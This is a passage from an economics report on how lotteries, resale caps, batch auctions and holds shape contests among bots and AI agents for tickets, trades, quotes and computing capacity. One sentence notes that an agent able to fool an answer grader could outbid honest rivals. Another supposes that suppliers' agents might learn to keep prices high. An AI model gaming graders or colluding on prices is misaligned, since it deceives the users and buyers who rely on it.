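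The laboratory groups were much smaller than the number of people seeking appointments at a busy consulate, but the reasoning doesn't depend on group size. *Allocation of online appointments* (Hagenbach and Kübler, 2021) recommends the same system for residence-permit appointments in France, with perhaps a week to apply. Applicants could rank the available times, and those who didn't get an appointment would have proof that they had tried, which some need in court.

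### Named tickets and empty seats

Concerts and sports events rarely check identities as carefully as consulates do. Hakimov and colleagues report that scalping continued when FIFA used a draw for 2018 World Cup tickets. They don't expect their own system to work where checking names is too burdensome, according to the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021).

Some artists have tried to limit resale anyway. Tickets for Miley Cyrus's 2007 tour cost at most $64 and sold out in about 12 minutes, and some then appeared online for more than $2,000. For her 2009 tour, fans had to show at the door the credit card they had used to buy their tickets. Bhave and Budish report that this eliminated resale.

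Hakimov and colleagues suggest that organizers could save time by checking a random sample of people, but the sample might have to be large. Suppose a $100 ticket is worth $250 to a fan. If the organizer checks one person in five and turns away anyone with the wrong name, a resold ticket is still worth $200 to that fan, ignoring the possibility of a wasted trip. The organizer would have to check 60% of the audience to bring that value down to the original $100 price. Fewer checks might be enough if the organizer also banned the accounts that had sold the tickets.

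Strict resale limits also stop people from passing on tickets they can't use. Which?, a UK consumer group, found that 8% of UK adults had resold a ticket online, and 63% of those did so because they could no longer attend. At the 2012 London Olympics, many tickets went to corporate sponsors who found out too late that they couldn't use them, and large blocks of seats stayed empty. An organizer can reduce this problem by refunding unwanted tickets, perhaps for a small fee, and offering them to the next people in the draw.

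### Resale price caps in late 2026

A price cap lets people resell tickets but limits what they can charge. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the resale of live events tickets* (2025) proposes a ban on reselling tickets for more than their original cost, including unavoidable fees. The proposals would also cap resale platforms' fees and stop people from reselling more tickets than the original seller allowed them to buy. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the government was considering exemptions for charities and for debenture holders, who have bought long-term rights to seats.

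These rules are not yet law. In *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law* (2026), published on December 1, the UK government promised to bring a bill to Parliament within weeks. Companies that break the rules, including social media companies, could face fines of up to 10% of their global turnover.

The United States has no national cap on ticket resale prices. Houghton (2026) reports in *CA, NC, DC, VT, ME Laws Limit Ticket Resale After Feds Fail* that federal ticket reform has stalled while states including Maine, Vermont and North Carolina take action. Washington, DC, is due to cap resale prices at 10% above face value from January 1, 2027, for most concerts and other non-sports events. Resale companies including SeatGeek have sued to block the law, arguing that it would regulate sales between people in other states, which is a matter for Congress (Lind, 2026, *Online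 Resellers Sue To Block DC's RESALE Act*).

In California, a 10% cap on ticket resale for independent venues failed in a Senate committee in August, although a separate bill against bots moved forward (Hypebot's *California’s 10% Ticket Resale Cap Dies in Senate Committee* (2026)). In July, the governor of Massachusetts announced plans for a cap (Law360's *Mass. Anti-Scalping Bill Aims To Rein In Resale Ticket Costs*). Shearer argues that the Federal Trade Commission could act without a new law by treating resale above face value as an unfair practice.

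A resale price cap reduces profit most where markups are largest. If a cap had limited the ticket broker Key Investment Group to charging 10% more than it paid, it would have gained at most $33 on an average Taylor Swift ticket instead of the alleged $534. On its average ticket for all concerts, the same cap would have reduced an $18 gain by only about $3. The UK's proposed cap would remove the whole margin.

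The UK government's *Ticketing Consultation and Call for Evidence* (2025) estimates that its resale price cap would save fans £37 per resale ticket. This forecast depends on sellers obeying the law. Some respondents warned that sales would move to places where buyers have less protection, or that the original sellers would raise their prices.

A cap on resale prices can also start a new race among buyers. If a ticket worth $250 appears on a resale site for $110, the first buyer gets a bargain, and a bot that watches new listings will usually be first. The bot's owner can't legally resell the ticket at a large profit, so most of the competitors will probably be people who want to attend, or their AI agents. The site could avoid the race by collecting requests for each concert and drawing a name whenever a ticket becomes available.

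### Choosing between them

Auctions and resale at market prices both favor the rich. A lottery gives rich and poor the same chance of a ticket, but a keen fan does no better in it than someone who entered on a whim. Unrestricted resale would let the keen fan buy a ticket from a winner, but it would also bring back the market price and attract resellers to the lottery.

An operator can make a lottery better reflect what people want without using money, for example by limiting each person to a few entries a year so that people save them for the events they care about most. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving extra chances to people with urgent needs or long waits.

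The best choice depends on what the seller wants:

| Aim | Best choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Earn as much as possible and leave little for resellers | An auction, or fixed prices based on resale values | People with less money miss out |
| Give equal access to a public service | A lottery with identity checks | It ignores urgency unless the office gives some people extra chances |
| Keep concert seats cheap for fans | A low price, a lottery and named tickets with refunds | Checking names is slow, and people can't sell or give tickets to friends |
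| Limit resellers' profits where checking names is impractical | A lottery and a resale price cap | Some sales may move to a black market |

A sneaker company has fewer options, since it can't check who wears the shoes. If it wants to keep prices low, it has to make extra accounts expensive enough that resellers gain little from entering the lottery, and accept that some winners will resell their pair.

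Sellers can also use different rules for different seats. *Hamilton* sold 46 seats a night for $10 through a lottery and barred winners from reselling them, while charging $895 for some of its other good seats.

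## Whether the market's operator gains from better rules

A remedy can work well and still lose money for the operator that would have to introduce it. Ticketmaster's auctions roughly doubled revenue from the best concert seats, but the company had nearly stopped holding them by 2012. Economists proposed batch auctions for stock exchanges in 2015, and no major exchange has switched to them.

### Why stock exchanges keep the speed race

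*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) models exchanges that earn money from trading fees and from selling traders faster access.

Competition pushes trading fees almost to zero. Under US rules, any listed share can trade on every exchange, and no exchange may fill an order at a worse price than another is displaying. Brokers can therefore send each order wherever it costs least. In 2015 the average fee was $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade, or one cent for 100 shares.

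Selling speed is more profitable than charging trading fees because each exchange has a monopoly on fast access to its own market. Only Nasdaq can rent out space next to Nasdaq's computers, and a fast connection there doesn't help a trader win a race on the New York Stock Exchange. Budish and colleagues estimate from company filings that the three main US exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million in 2015 from renting out this space and selling fast data feeds, several times what they earned from trading fees. If that income grew by 10% a year, it reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022.

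Exchanges can't take the whole prize from speed races, because fast firms can threaten to post their quotes elsewhere. The model gives an upper limit for *M* exchanges and *N* fast firms:

exchanges' share of the prize < *M* / ((*M* − 1) × (*N* − 1))

With three exchanges and six fast firms, the limit is 30%. Suppose the prize is $100 million a year and the exchanges split their part evenly. Their yearly profits then depend on how many of them switch to batch auctions:

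| Exchanges using batch auctions | Profit of each one that switched | Profit of each one that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Less than $10 million |
| One | More than $83 million | $0 |
| Two or more | $0 | $0 |

If only one exchange runs batch auctions, it attracts all the trading because its spreads are narrower, and it can charge a fee equal to most of what investors save. Once a second exchange copies the design, competition pushes that fee to zero, and the exchanges can no longer make money by selling faster access.

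Whether switching pays depends on how long rivals take to copy it. At an interest rate of 5%, $10 million a year forever is worth $200 million today. A one-year lead at $83 million a year is worth about $79 million, while a three-year lead is worth $226 million. Exchanges that expect rivals to copy them quickly will therefore all keep the race, even without an agreement to do so.

A new exchange has no income from speed to lose, but it must pay to enter the market. IEX raised more than $100 million before it became an exchange. Among existing US exchanges, only the Chicago Stock Exchange, a very small one, made a proposal that would have fully removed the race. It asked in 2017 to add a selective speed bump, and larger exchanges objected. The New York Stock Exchange's group then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

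### How far the model explains the record

The model assumes that investors' orders always go to the exchange with the best price. In practice, some brokers favor exchanges that pay them rebates, and whole-cent pricing can hide a batch auction's slightly better price. Budish and colleagues acknowledge both problems. An exchange that switched to batch auctions might therefore attract much less trading than the model predicts, and this risk would also discourage exchanges from switching.

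Exchanges may also doubt the remedy. In Taiwan, batch auctions reduced losses to faster traders but saved investors little overall. Regulators have also been an obstacle, and the SEC rejected Cboe's proposal for a selective delay in 2020. Cboe made that proposal even though it already sold speed on its exchanges, which is hard to explain if established companies simply protect their income. But Cboe wanted the delay on only one of its smaller exchanges, which fits better with the model's prediction that the exchanges with the least income from speed will change their rules first.

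The revenue estimate may overstate what exchanges would lose, since some customers buy fast data for other reasons. But even part of a billion dollars a year gives exchanges a strong reason to leave the rules alone. Investors have little reason to press for change, because speed races cost each of them so little. The total cost is large, however. Worldwide, over all future years, it has a present value of about $100 billion at a 5% interest rate.

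### Ticketmaster's income from resale

Ticket sellers don't face the same pressure on fees. Budish and colleagues note that platforms for tickets, rides and holiday rentals commonly charge 10% to 30%. A fan who wants a particular seat can't buy it from a competing seller at the original price.

If the ticket seller also runs a resale site, it can earn more when a broker gets the ticket. Suppose it charges $15 on a $100 ticket. If a fan buys the ticket and goes to the concert, the company earns $15. If a broker buys it and resells it on the same company's site for $180, a further 20% fee brings in another $36. An effective limit on brokers would cost the company that $36. (These numbers are invented.)

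In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed ticket limits. According to the complaint, an internal review found that five brokers had 6,345 accounts and 246,407 concert tickets. The complaint quotes an executive as writing that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". It also alleges that Ticketmaster rejected a stronger identity check in 2021 because it would have been too effective. Resale fees brought in $3.7 billion from 2019 to 2024, according to the complaint.

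Live Nation denies wrongdoing and argues that Congress aimed the BOTS Act at people who get around a ticket seller's controls, and that the FTC is turning the law against the seller. In October 2025 it nevertheless told two senators that it would stop resellers from holding several accounts and remove concert tickets from TradeDesk, its software for brokers. If it did so, the threat of a penalty led to changes that years of complaints from fans had not.

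A federal judge ruled in September 2026 that the case could go ahead, as Houghton (2026) reports in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026) lists the case among those the company still faces in 2027.

In a separate antitrust case, the Justice Department settled mid-trial and let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster, while a group of states continued and won a jury verdict (Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*). Even if the states succeed in separating the two companies, Ticketmaster could still earn fees from both the first sale and the resale.

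### Which platforms admit AI agents

Shops now have to decide whether customers may send AI agents to buy for them. Their policies in late 2026 differ widely:

| Company | Policy toward outside AI agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks them, including Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok, while building its own |
| eBay | Since February 2026, its user agreement has banned agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission |
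| Gap and Coach | Let agents browse but not check out |
| Walmart | Admits them, with a separate profile in the customer's account and a spending limit the customer sets |
| QVC and Shopify | Admit them |
| American Express | Told customers in November 2026 that agents signing in with their passwords might lose access |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents from paying with card details that customers have given them |

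An audit in August found that Target sometimes blocked agents by mistake, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026), which quotes a CNBC report at length.

Amazon has done the most to keep agents out. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as a human user and broken federal and California laws against computer hacking. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order on August 4.

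Comet runs on the customer's computer. The assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about what to do next. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the appeals court held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

The ruling is narrow. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the answer could differ for an agent that acts more independently or contacts a shop from its maker's servers. Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the case to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied brokers with ticket-buying software. That company also relayed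 the brokers' requests through its own internet addresses, so an agent's maker may become liable if it helps customers in similar ways.

On September 10 the appeals court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)), and the case is back in the district court. The loss didn't force Amazon to admit agents, because a shop that can't use hacking law against an agent's maker can still refuse the agent's orders. Ten days after the appeals court's decision, Amazon began blocking Muse, according to dates in International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026).

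### Protection from fraud or protection of advertising

Shops and banks have good reasons to be careful. An agent with a customer's password can do almost anything the customer can, and it is often unclear who pays when a purchase goes wrong. In a Visa test of 22 models, agents failed about 43% of shopping tasks, and in more than half of the failures they bought something that didn't meet the customer's requirements. Shops may have to take those products back. Resellers could also use agents to buy up scarce goods.

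Heavy traffic is a weaker explanation for now. Agents make only 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, according to Bain research that Slashdot also quotes, although they may view many pages per order.

Perplexity argues instead that Amazon is protecting its advertising and its chance to sell customers extra products (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). Perplexity has an interest in that argument, but Amazon does earn a lot from advertising. Its annual report for 2024 shows $56.2 billion in advertising revenue, almost 9% of its total sales. Walmart reported about $4.4 billion in advertising revenue for the year that ended in January 2025, less than 1% of its total revenue.

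Suppose agents would place 1,000 orders at a shop, which makes a $5 profit on the goods in each order. Customers who visit the site themselves bring in another $4 each through advertising and extra purchases. If the shop blocks agents and 700 of the customers come to the site themselves, it gains $2,800 from those visits and loses $1,500 on the other 300 orders. If only 500 come, it gains $2,000 and loses $2,500, so it would do better to admit the agents.

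A shop that people visit out of habit therefore has the most to gain from blocking agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that 59.7% of shoppers' latest AI-assisted purchases still ended on Amazon's website. A smaller shop that blocks the agent may never see the customer.

Despite its openness, Walmart still tries to sell extras. When customers with linked accounts pick a product in Google's Gemini, Walmart recommends other products to go with it (Walmart, 2026). The company has also said it needs advertising designed for agents (Walmart, 2025).

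The two explanations predict different policies. A shop worried mainly about fraud would admit agents that identify themselves and pay with a limited card, while one worried about advertising would keep out even well-behaved agents until they bring it income. Amazon fits the advertising explanation better. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company to work with outside agents eventually, but only with the right "value exchange". The appeals court also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing, at least on the evidence it had seen. Still, Amazon's complaint that Comet hid its identity is reasonable, since a shop can't set rules for agents it can't recognize.

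The banks are more likely trying to prevent fraud. Using shared passwords and card numbers is risky whichever agent does it, and American Express and JPMorgan are restricting it. They may also gain commercially. *American Express Wants to Influence Where Consumers Shop* (Rivett, 2026) reports that American Express is developing its own payments for AI agents. eBay's policy could fit either explanation, because requiring human review slows resellers' bots and also keeps customers looking at the site.

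### When an operator will act without being forced

Some operators do adopt remedies on their own. eBay is extending its auctions when bids come late, and it earns more when prices rise. Base introduced a minimum fee after bots had filled much of its capacity. The German Foreign Office asked economists for help with scalpers, from whom it earned nothing. These cases and the ones above suggest five questions:

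1. Does the operator earn money from the contest? Exchanges sell speed to the racers and Ticketmaster collects fees on resale, so both lose income if the contest shrinks.
2. Who would receive the savings? Ticketmaster's auctions moved brokers' profits mainly to artists. eBay keeps a percentage of any increase in price.
3. Does the operator bear the cost of the failure? Overloaded servers are its own problem, but a fan who pays a broker twice the original price may cost it nothing.
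4. Can customers leave? They can switch exchanges in an instant, but a fan can't choose who sells tickets to a concert.
5. How soon could rivals copy the remedy? If they can do so within months, the first operator to adopt it may never recover what it gave up.

Regulators can change whether an operator gains from better rules without choosing a design for every market. Budish and colleagues suggest giving the first exchange that eliminates the speed race a temporary exclusive right to its design, as drug companies get for some new medicines. They roughly estimate that one to two years might be enough to attract a new exchange. In 2019 the SEC invited proposals along these lines, but only for rarely traded stocks, where speed races do the least harm. Penalizing ticket sellers for ignoring their own purchase limits would make tolerating brokers less profitable.

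Competition helps only if customers switch. Walmart's policy puts pressure on Amazon if people who like using an agent start buying their groceries and televisions at Walmart. While agents account for so few purchases, Amazon loses little by waiting.

Selling priority is the remedy operators are most likely to adopt on their own, because it earns them money. It also gives them a reason to keep the prize large. Arbitrum proposed ending its priority auction only after the income had fallen to about $2 million a year. A shop could similarly charge sellers for the page positions that AI agents favor. Amazon might well admit outside agents on those terms, but the agents' customers could end up paying more, since sellers in those positions can raise their prices.

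## Forecasts for four markets of AI agents

Operators often keep rules that protect their own income, so a forecast should start from a market's existing rules. It should then cover what is scarce, what determines which rival wins, what one more attempt costs, how similar the agents are and who profits from the rules. These factors differ greatly between the two consumer markets and the two business markets. Prices, costs and reply times in the worked examples are invented unless a source is named.

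### Personal agents buying ordinary goods

A customer asks an agent for a kettle under $50. The agent visits several shops and buys at a posted price. Shops serve whoever pays first, but if a shop has 1,000 kettles and 300 buyers, an agent that arrives an hour later gets the same kettle at the same price. Nobody has a reason to pay for a faster agent, because arriving early gains the customer nothing.

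Customers should gain from easier price comparison. Suppose three shops charge $38, $41 and $45 for the same item. A customer who picks one at random pays $41.33 on average, while one whose agent checks all three pays $38. Long lists led to worse purchases in the simulated market of Bansal and colleagues, so an agent may do better by comparing five well-chosen shops than a hundred.

An extra page view costs the agent almost nothing, so shops will probably get many more visits per sale. A small pay-per-crawl fee could cover the cost of serving those visits without discouraging comparison shopping.

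Shops are likely to respond by making prices harder to compare. The $41 shop could list its kettle at $36 and add $8 for delivery at checkout. An agent that compares only listed prices would choose that shop and pay $44. Shops could prevent this by showing agents the full price, including delivery, before they choose. They may not do this on their own, but a company that makes shopping agents can have them skip any shop that hides its delivery charge.

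If many agents choose the same fitness watch, it may sell out while similar ones stay in stock. Most customers who miss it lose little, because their agents can buy one of the others.

A limited release is different because there may be no good substitute. Better matching helps most when customers want different things. Aldridge reports a simulation in which ten shopping agents competed for ten headphones, each a different model. The agents reported how much their customers cared about features such as battery life and sound quality, and a program used these reports to assign the headphones. When all the customers had mainstream tastes, no fixed assignment could leave every customer better off than a random draw. After Aldridge replaced four of them with customers who had unusual tastes, the program achieved 99.1% of the highest possible total value, although one customer still did worse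 than in a random draw.

### Sellers' agents answering a request

A homeowner's agent asks for a plumber to replace a leaking tap, and plumbers' agents reply with prices. No rule favors the earliest reply, but the homeowner's agent may accept it anyway because of first-proposal bias. Suppose four replies arrive:

| Plumber | Reply arrives after | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | $150 |
| B | 6 seconds | $140 |
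| C | 15 seconds | $120 |
| D | 40 seconds | $110 |

If the job costs any plumber $100 in time and materials, plumber A makes a $50 profit by replying first. With 1,000 such jobs a day, replying first is worth a total of $50,000 a day. Sending a reply costs a fraction of a cent, so plumbers' agents will probably answer every request, and some will send a standard price without reading the details.

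The platform can remove most of the advantage of speed by holding all offers for 60 seconds and then showing them together. The homeowner then pays $110 instead of $150. Whether the saving is worth the wait depends on how urgent the job is:

| How long the platform holds offers | Best price | Saving compared with the first reply | Saving if each second of delay costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $140 | $10 | $2 |
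| 20 seconds | $120 | $30 | $12 |
| 60 seconds | $110 | $40 | −$18 |

A minute's wait hardly matters for a leaking tap, but it does for a burst pipe that causes $1 of damage a second. In that case, a 60-second hold is worse than accepting the first reply, and a 20-second hold is better than either. The platform could let customers choose a shorter hold. They would have little reason to call every job urgent, because they would usually pay more with a shorter hold.

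A plumber may also take another job while the platform holds the offer. Suppose the repair is worth $200 to the homeowner, and one request in 20 fails because of the wait. Accepting the first reply leaves the homeowner $50 better off, while waiting still leaves them $85.50 better off on average (95% × $90). The platform could reduce failures by requiring plumbers to keep their offers open for two minutes.

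Plumbers would otherwise have kept most of the $40 saved in this example, so the $40 doesn't measure wasted spending. The hold reduces waste if plumbers stop paying for faster replies, or if the job goes to someone who can do it at a lower cost. Plumber A would also have a reason to ask for less than $150.

If plumbers can see one another's offers during the hold, their agents will wait until the last second and undercut the best one by a dollar. If the homeowner's agent favors offers at the top of a list, the platform needs to shuffle them. Accepting only the first five replies to each request would bring back the race to reply first.

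Ride-hailing companies already use short holds. Uber, for example, collects ride requests for a few seconds and matches them with drivers as a group. This shows that a brief hold is practical, but it doesn't show that a hold lowers prices, because Uber sets the fares itself.

A platform that charges plumbers 15% of the price earns $22.50 on a $150 job and $16.50 on a $110 job, so it may keep immediate replies unless lower prices attract enough new customers. The company that makes the homeowner's agent doesn't have this conflict of interest if the customer pays it directly, and it can hold the offers without the platform's help.

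### Procurement agents asking suppliers for quotes

Companies already use software to negotiate purchases that their staff have no time for. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart had more than 100,000 suppliers, about 20% of them on standard terms that often went unnegotiated. Hiring enough people to bargain with these suppliers would have cost more than it saved.

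Walmart instead tested a chatbot that negotiated with suppliers' human staff. According to ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the roughly 100 suppliers invited and saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated. The talks took 11 days on average, so the benefit came from the low cost of bargaining rather than its speed.

Companies differ in how much authority they give such software. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the logistics research center MIT CTL, reports that Walmart's system can settle terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. At Maersk, a shipping company, a person still approves the final agreement.

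Customers of Lio, a start-up that makes procurement agents, begin by approving every round. They later let agents handle purchases worth up to hundreds of thousands of dollars, Lio's chief executive says in 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, a Chinese report on an October 2026 interview. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) likewise reports that companies are still working out how much authority to give agents.

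When suppliers use agents too, the result will depend on how the buyer compares their offers. Suppose a company needs a year's supply of boxes, which three suppliers could provide at costs of $80,000, $90,000 and $95,000. The suppliers compete for a profit equal to the contract price minus the winner's cost.

**Open rounds with a deadline.** Each supplier sees the best offer and can undercut it. If all three have time to respond, the price falls to just under $90,000 and the supplier with the lowest costs wins. But if the best offer is $100,000 with one second left, a fast agent can win by offering $99,990, even if it works for the supplier with the highest costs. The company then pays about $10,000 more than it needed to. Extending the deadline long enough after each late offer prevents this, as in consumer auctions.

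Brazil's federal purchasing site is the closest measured example. Until October 2019, an official would announce that an auction was about to close, and the system would end it at a random moment within the next 30 minutes. Since everyone could see the best price, a supplier's chance of winning depended on how much of that time it spent in the lead.

A bot could stay in the lead while barely undercutting its rivals. *Uso de robôs nos pregões eletrônicos* (Jezini Netto, 2015), a presentation from Brazil's federal audit court, shows bids from one auction. A company bid R$1,700,000, and a rival's bot undercut it by R$6.14 0.59 seconds later. When the company lowered its price to R$1,680,000, the bot undercut that by R$4.49 in about two seconds. The company cut its price again 80 seconds after its R$1,700,000 bid. The bot had led for 97% of that time, although the company had made nearly all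 of the price reduction.

To slow the bots down, the government made suppliers wait 20 seconds between their own bids from January 2012. From January 2014, suppliers also had to wait three seconds before beating a rival's best bid. *Restrições a robôs em pregões eletrônicos* (Menegatti and Lucinda, 2024) compared nearly 4,900 ground coffee auctions on the federal site and on a São Paulo state site without these rules.

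The 20-second rule had no clear effect on prices. With both rules in force, federal prices were about 16.5% higher than the comparison predicted, and auctions attracted an average of 3.6 more bidders. Slower bidding may have attracted bidders by making the auctions seem fairer, and raised prices by giving suppliers fewer chances to undercut one another before the random end. But neither effect was statistically clear when the researchers allowed the two sites to follow different long-term trends, so the price increase is only weak evidence against slowing bots.

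Giving bidders more time to respond seems a better remedy than slowing their bids. In *Auction Length and Prices*, Borges De Oliveira, Fabregas Masllovet and Fazekas (2019) studied 112 million bids for 0.9 million items on the federal site. They estimated that increasing the average length of the random phase could reduce prices by 2.8%, saving R$540 million a year.

**Sealed bids.** Each supplier sends one private offer before the deadline, and the lowest wins. Speed helps an agent only if it would otherwise miss the deadline. The supplier with costs of $80,000 might ask $88,000 to try to undercut its rivals. If it asks $92,000 by mistake, the supplier with costs of $90,000 can win with an offer of $91,000, and the boxes cost more to produce than necessary.

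An agent may do worse by asking hundreds of suppliers for quotes than by asking a few. Suppose checking a request costs a supplier $2, and the contract would bring a $500 profit before that cost. If 500 equally good suppliers receive the request, each can expect to earn only $1 from answering, which is less than the cost of checking, so many will ignore it or send a careless quote. If ten receive it, each can expect to earn $50.

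Financial markets provide further evidence for asking only a few suppliers for prices. In a request for quote, a customer asks several dealers for a price and takes the best one. Aldridge cites research showing that customers for one kind of insurance against corporate defaults typically contact only a few dealers. One reason is the winner's curse. The dealer offering the best price is often the one that made the biggest mistake, so careful dealers charge more when they know they have many rivals. A request sent to hundreds of suppliers can also reveal a company's plans.

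**Repeated contact among a few suppliers.** A buyer can learn from repeated dealings. MIT CTL reports that Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. Pactum, which sells negotiating software, claims in *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* that savings averaged 11% on purchases with competing suppliers and 5.2% with only one. Competition may explain the difference, but the two groups probably also contain different kinds of purchases.

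Suppliers' agents can learn too, and they may learn to keep prices high. Suppose three suppliers take turns winning a monthly contract at $95,000, and fulfilling it costs each of them $80,000. Each makes an average profit of $5,000 a month. A supplier that undercuts the others out of turn makes almost $15,000 at once, but ends up worse off if the price war that follows eliminates its profits for more than three months. With seven suppliers, the price war would have to last more than seven months to deter undercutting, so high prices are harder to maintain.

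The buyer can make such an arrangement less stable by inviting a new supplier to each round and combining small contracts into larger, less frequent ones. It is less clear what the buyer should publish. Aldridge cites studies in which publishing the prices of corporate bond trades reduced customers' costs, because customers had known less than dealers about fair prices. In procurement, publishing every winning price would also help suppliers notice when one of them had undercut the rest. A private company could keep the offers secret, while a government may have to publish them so the public can check for corruption.

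For ordinary supplies, sealed bids from perhaps five to ten suppliers are probably the best default. Open rounds with extensions are more useful when suppliers are unsure of the right price and can learn from one another's offers.

### Agents competing for computing capacity and tasks

AI agents need computing capacity, and in some proposed markets they would also compete for work. Cloud companies usually rent out servers at posted prices and turn customers away when the servers run out. Amazon Web Services auctioned its spare capacity until 2017, then switched to prices that it adjusts gradually with supply and demand.

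First-come access at a fixed price causes a race whenever capacity is scarce. Suppose an hour on a popular chip costs $2 but is worth $5 to many agents, so whoever gets it gains $3. If each request costs a hundredth of a cent, the formula for speculative blockchain bots predicts about 30,000 requests for one available hour. Agents would probably send fewer, but they would still have a strong reason to keep checking and to reserve capacity before they needed it.

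Raising the price until demand matches supply removes most of that race. If 100 hours are available, and 250 agents each want one at $2 but only 100 do at $5, a $5 price leaves little to compete for. But a posted price that is too high wastes capacity. If an idle hour costs $1 to provide and the posted price is $4, an agent that values it at $3 leaves, and the two sides lose a possible gain of $2. Aldridge notes that under x402, a payment standard that Coinbase launched in 2025, a server posts a price and the agent pays it or leaves.

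An auction can find a price without the seller having to guess it, but it doesn't always do better than posted prices. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, simulated agents buying computing services with deadlines. Their auction-like market beat posted prices at medium demand. At high demand, it did worse in four of six settings than posted prices that responded to demand.

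Agents may also need several services at once. In the researchers' example, a city's traffic agent needs street cameras, nearby computers to process the video and an AI model in the cloud. Winning only two of the three is useless, as is an alert that arrives after the car has passed. When services shared resources in an overlapping pattern, the simulated market's simple allocation method missed the best result in 14.7% of high-demand rounds. Selling the services as one package solved this and reduced typical delays by 16% to 17%, not counting any delay added by the packaging itself. However, the market accepted less work.

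*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction for tasks rather than capacity, in which agents bid for the right to answer a user's request. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the request and receives a reward that depends on the quality of the answer.

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents. Agent A is right 90% of the time and spends 1 cent on computing, so the task is worth 8 cents to it. Agent B spends the same but is right 80% of the time, so the task is worth 7 cents to it. If A bids 7.1 cents, it wins and expects to keep 0.9 cents. If A tries to keep more by bidding 6.5 cents and B bids 6.6, B wins, and the task produces an expected 7 cents of value instead of 8.

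In theory, such mistakes could cost up to 37% of the best possible value. The researchers, who work at Google, prove that close competition reduces this risk:

guaranteed share of the best possible value = 63% + 37% × *a*

Here *a* measures how strong the second-best agent is. If that agent's value for the task is always at least half the average top value, *a* is 0.5 and the guarantee rises to about 82%.

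The losses in their simulation were much smaller. They used the recorded answers of 110 language models to more than 30,000 questions and calculated how profit-seeking agents would bid:

| How the platform assigns questions | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|
| To a random model | 54.2% |
| All to the best single model | 78.1% |
| To the best model for each of 20 types of question | 89.4% |
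| By auction | 99.2% |

Even when the researchers searched for the most harmful bidding patterns, the auction achieved 98.8% of the possible value. But when one strong model faced three weak ones, the winner bid 29.1% less than the task was worth to it, and the market lost 5.1% of the possible value. Replacing one weak model with a second strong one reduced the loss to 0.8%.

These results probably overstate how well the auction would work. Each simulated agent bid using its actual chance of answering a particular question correctly, while the rule based on 20 types of question used only the type. A real agent that overestimates its ability would bid too much and win tasks that others could do better. The auction also depends on accurate grading, because an agent that can fool the grader with a bad answer can profitably bid more than an honest rival. The researchers assume that users pay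 exactly what an answer is worth to them, so the 99.2% doesn't show that users get a good deal.

The platform can exclude weak models before the bidding, at the risk of excluding the best one for an unusual task. It can also enter its own model and bid exactly what the task is worth to that model. If that is 6 cents, another agent has to bid more to win. This works only if the platform bids honestly, so it should have to commit to its bid before seeing the others.

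Prices that follow demand are probably the best choice for capacity that agents need within seconds. Auctions are more promising for tasks where several strong agents know more about their own abilities than the platform does. First-come access is reasonable when there is enough for everyone.

### What would prove the forecasts wrong

Confidence in these forecasts should be highest where researchers have already measured bots under nearly the same rule, lower where the only evidence comes from simulations, and lowest where the simulated programs also learn differently from today's AI agents.

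| Forecast | Closest measured market | Confidence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents don't race for goods in ample supply | Ordinary online shopping | High | Faster agents regularly get lower prices or more completed orders while goods stay in stock |
| Shopping agents reduce what customers pay | Simulated restaurant market | Medium | Customers who receive an agent at random pay as much for the same goods, including delivery, as those without one |
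| Sellers race to answer requests | Simulated restaurant market | Low to medium | Delaying a seller's replies by a few seconds doesn't reduce its orders |
| In open procurement rounds, a fixed deadline leads to late bidding | eBay auctions and Brazil's procurement auctions | High | Suppliers' agents bid no later than they do when late offers extend the deadline |
| Repeated contact among a few suppliers raises prices | Simulated pricing programs | Low | Prices stay as low as in similar purchases where new suppliers keep joining |
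| Underpriced computing capacity attracts floods of requests | Low-fee blockchains | High | Failed requests don't increase as the gap between price and value grows |
| Auctions give most tasks to nearly the best agent | Simulation with 110 models | Low to medium | Losing agents often do better work for the same cost, even with several strong bidders |

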